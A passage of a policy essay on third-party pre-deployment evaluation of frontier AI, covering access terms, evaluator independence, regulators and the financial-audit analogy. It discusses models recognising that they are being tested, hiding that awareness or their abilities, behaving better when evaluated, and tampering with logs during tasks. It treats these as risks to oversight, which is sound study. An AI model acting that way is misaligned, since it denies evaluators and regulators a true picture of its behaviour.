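If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of 2,400 clean runs would be 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 9 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out rates above about 1 in 800. The developer's claim is therefore plausible but not yet established. Establishing it at that confidence would take 2,995 clean runs in total, which means three more days of testing at the same speed. The evaluator had asked for eight more days, so the regulator can see that the question is still open because of the launch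 date.

Suppose also that in 240 of the runs the model wrote in its chain of thought that the task might be a test. Excluding those leaves 2,160 runs, which rule out only rates above about 1 in 720. The model may also have recognised the test in other runs without writing it down. The evaluator wanted the activations partly to check for this, but the developer refused to provide them. In the EU, the regulator could consider using its own powers to obtain them.

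The filters and the action monitor were off, so the result applies to the model alone, and the finished product might do better. The test did not cover users who deliberately ask the model to tamper with its logs. The result also applies only to checkpoint 4, so the regulator should ask what the final week of training changed.

The regulator can reach all these conclusions without assigning an access level. Twelve business days is too short for AL1 on the original scale, but RUSI's table puts access to the raw chain of thought at AL2. Either label would hide facts that the record includes.

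### Secrets and launch dates

A developer gives away little by publishing such a record, but a minimum requirement could oblige it to reveal secrets or delay a launch.

To protect secrets, Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access their test needs, and that developers build environments that make it hard to extract anything more. This works well for a narrow test with a known question, but less well for embedded evaluators, whose main advantage is that they may come across problems nobody thought to ask about.

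Secure environments may eventually make deep access safer, but developers will still face pressure to launch quickly. A developer that allows a month of testing may lose customers to a rival that allows a week, so each company has an incentive to keep tests short, even if all of them would accept longer tests that applied to everyone. Unlike a voluntary minimum testing period, a binding one would weaken this incentive.

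### Evaluators who depend on the developer

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator that documents every refusal may fear that the developer will choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. This makes the entry on refused requests one of the riskiest for the evaluator to fill in, although it is also among the most useful to readers.

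Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access influences current evaluations. He also finds gaps in its conflict-of-interest questions. Its checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, which misses anyone who left last month or is considering a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months.

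Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of the talks, which the checklist had not asked about. He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the arrangement.

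Readers need to know about such ties, even though they don't prove that a finding is wrong. An eleventh entry could list the evaluators' past, present and prospective ties to the developer and its competitors, which would fit under "auditor identity" in *Audit Cards*. Brundage and colleagues go beyond disclosure and recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying for audits. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

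If every evaluator had to list the requests that developers refused, such a list would look less like a complaint about a particular developer, but someone would need the authority to require it.

### Who could settle the terms

Hurel and colleagues name several forums that could work on shared practices, including the developers' Frontier Model Forum, the AI Evaluator Forum and RUSI's own taskforce. These groups can draft terms but can't make a developer accept them.

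The European Commission can set rules on access within the EU for its own tests. When these rules were still a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed their explicit references to weights, hosting infrastructure and the access that employees have. It argued that naming these provides legal certainty and reduces the risk of long legal battles over the Commission's powers. But the rules don't set the terms of a private contract between a developer and an evaluator such as METR.

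Buyers and insurers could have some influence without a new regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements, with stricter ones for health and defence, and that they specify when developers need explicit insurance against AI risks. A health ministry could, for example, refuse to buy any model without a completed evaluation record. This would only influence developers that want the ministry's business, but large developers often sell to governments.

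### Different national aims

Governments also want different things from evaluations. In 2025 the US refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security, including the search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. The EU's AI Act also covers health, safety and fundamental rights.

These aims call for different kinds of access. An American institute that suspects that a foreign model contains a backdoor may have to test it without the developer's help, so rules on what developers must provide would help the institute little. A European regulator studying a model's effects on rights might want records of how people use it. Governments may also be reluctant to let foreign evaluators examine their own leading companies' models, or to publish detailed findings about cyberattacks.

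Security rules could also conflict. In their proposals for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, while the Commission may order a developer not to log the Commission's tests. The RUSI proposals don't apply to regulators, so these rules don't yet contradict each other. They could if a regulator and a private evaluator shared a test environment, and the parties would then have to decide whose secrets to protect first.

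### Definitions that age

RUSI defines a pre-deployment evaluation as one that takes place before a model's release. Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise when a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. An evaluator could therefore test a model that the developer's staff have used for months and still truthfully call the test pre-deployment. To close this gap, a shared standard's entry on the stage of evaluation would have to include internal use.

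An agreement that guarantees "the raw chain of thought" could also give evaluators weaker evidence each year, even if their access stays the same. Apollo Research (2026) describes the chain of thought as a primary way to detect that a model recognises a test, because the model sometimes says so in its reasoning, as several 2026 models did. But Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness.

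In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends that policymakers standardise outside access and ensure that models' reasoning stays readable to humans. The combination makes sense because a right to read the reasoning is of little use if nobody can understand it. But requiring readable reasoning would extend an access standard to how developers design their models, which they are likely to resist more strongly than access alone.

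### Objections to setting a standard now

An early standard might make today's poor practices permanent. OpenAI told NPR that it would share what it learns from its embedded assessments to help establish industry best practices. Its first agreements restrict which employees some evaluators can talk to, and a standard modelled on them might make that restriction seem normal.

This argument is stronger against fixing minimum requirements early than against adopting a common record. An evaluator who writes "interviews with six employees, all chosen by the developer" describes the restriction without approving it. Minimum requirements could expire after a year or two unless someone renews them, much as Hurel and colleagues want experts to review the Access–Risk Matrix periodically. Waiting also carries a risk, because developers and evaluators will keep signing contracts whose terms may become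 customary anyway.

A minimum could also become the most that any developer offers. If a standard required 20 business days, a company that had planned to give 30 might stop at 20. Fryc, in *Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, argues that companies are unlikely to exceed the bare minimum even without a clear rule, because access costs money and puts intellectual property and security at risk. This is one person's submission to a consultation, but SecureBio's four days with Astra fit his description. For an evaluator given so little time, a 20-day minimum would be a large improvement even if no developer exceeded it.

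The danger is greater for arrangements that already go well beyond common practice, such as METR's at Anthropic. One remedy is to make the minimum access depend on what the developer wants to claim. A developer that wants only to confirm its test scores could offer modest access, while one that wants to say its model never sabotaged its staff's work would have to open its internal records to evaluators. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are similar in that higher confidence requires deeper access. Tying access to claims would give developers a reason to exceed the lowest level if customers and regulators value the stronger claim.

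#### Full access and weak evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection in its title, and asks how to ensure that results are useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. An evaluator could receive everything on the AL3 list and still run a test that proves very little.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. Her example is a paper that reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, because a test found less of the protein in treated cells. The cells might make less of it, or they might break it down faster. More access to the same cells would not show which is happening unless the researchers ran a different test.

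The same can happen with AI. Stanford HAI warns against concluding that a system reasons like an expert mathematician because it solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, since expertise also requires common sense and adaptability. In the worked example, the developer makes a claim about coding tasks in general. If the evaluator used only short tasks that never required the model to touch its logs, 2,400 clean runs would provide little evidence about long tasks in which the logs interfere with the work, and access to activations would not correct the poor choice of tasks.

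This objection is correct, and it limits what any access standard can achieve. NPR reports that both AI companies and outside evaluators consider the science of evaluation far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. The entry on the claim helps because a reader can compare it with the tasks and notice the gap. But an evaluator can fill in all ten entries accurately after a bad test, so someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

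Access still matters despite this objection. Without access to fine-tuning or activations, even a careful evaluator may be unable to test properly whether a model conceals its abilities. Evidence also has to influence decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight with the developer.

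### What financial audit did differently

Financial auditors have much clearer rights than AI evaluators. British company law, for example, gives a company's auditor access to its books and accounts at all times, and lets the auditor demand explanations from its staff. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence on an important matter must qualify the opinion on the accounts or decline to give one. A company's refusal to provide evidence therefore affects the published conclusion, and the entry on refused requests would give refusals the same effect in AI evaluations.

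Brundage and colleagues draw on this field when they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the US and inspects those auditors' work. The nonprofit could hold AI auditors to account by revoking their accreditation.

The comparison with financial auditing fails in several ways. Companies prepare their accounts under detailed accounting rules, so an auditor has an agreed basis for judging them. Nobody has written equivalent rules for what a safe model looks like. Accounts also cover a fixed period, while a developer may change its model the day after the evaluation ends. And although managers may try to deceive an auditor, an evaluator faces the further problem that the model itself may behave better during the evaluation than in ordinary use.

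Clear rights of access did not make financial auditors independent. Companies usually pay their own auditors. The US created its audit oversight board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies whose auditors had approved their accounts. AI evaluators with the same access would still need protection from the companies that choose them.
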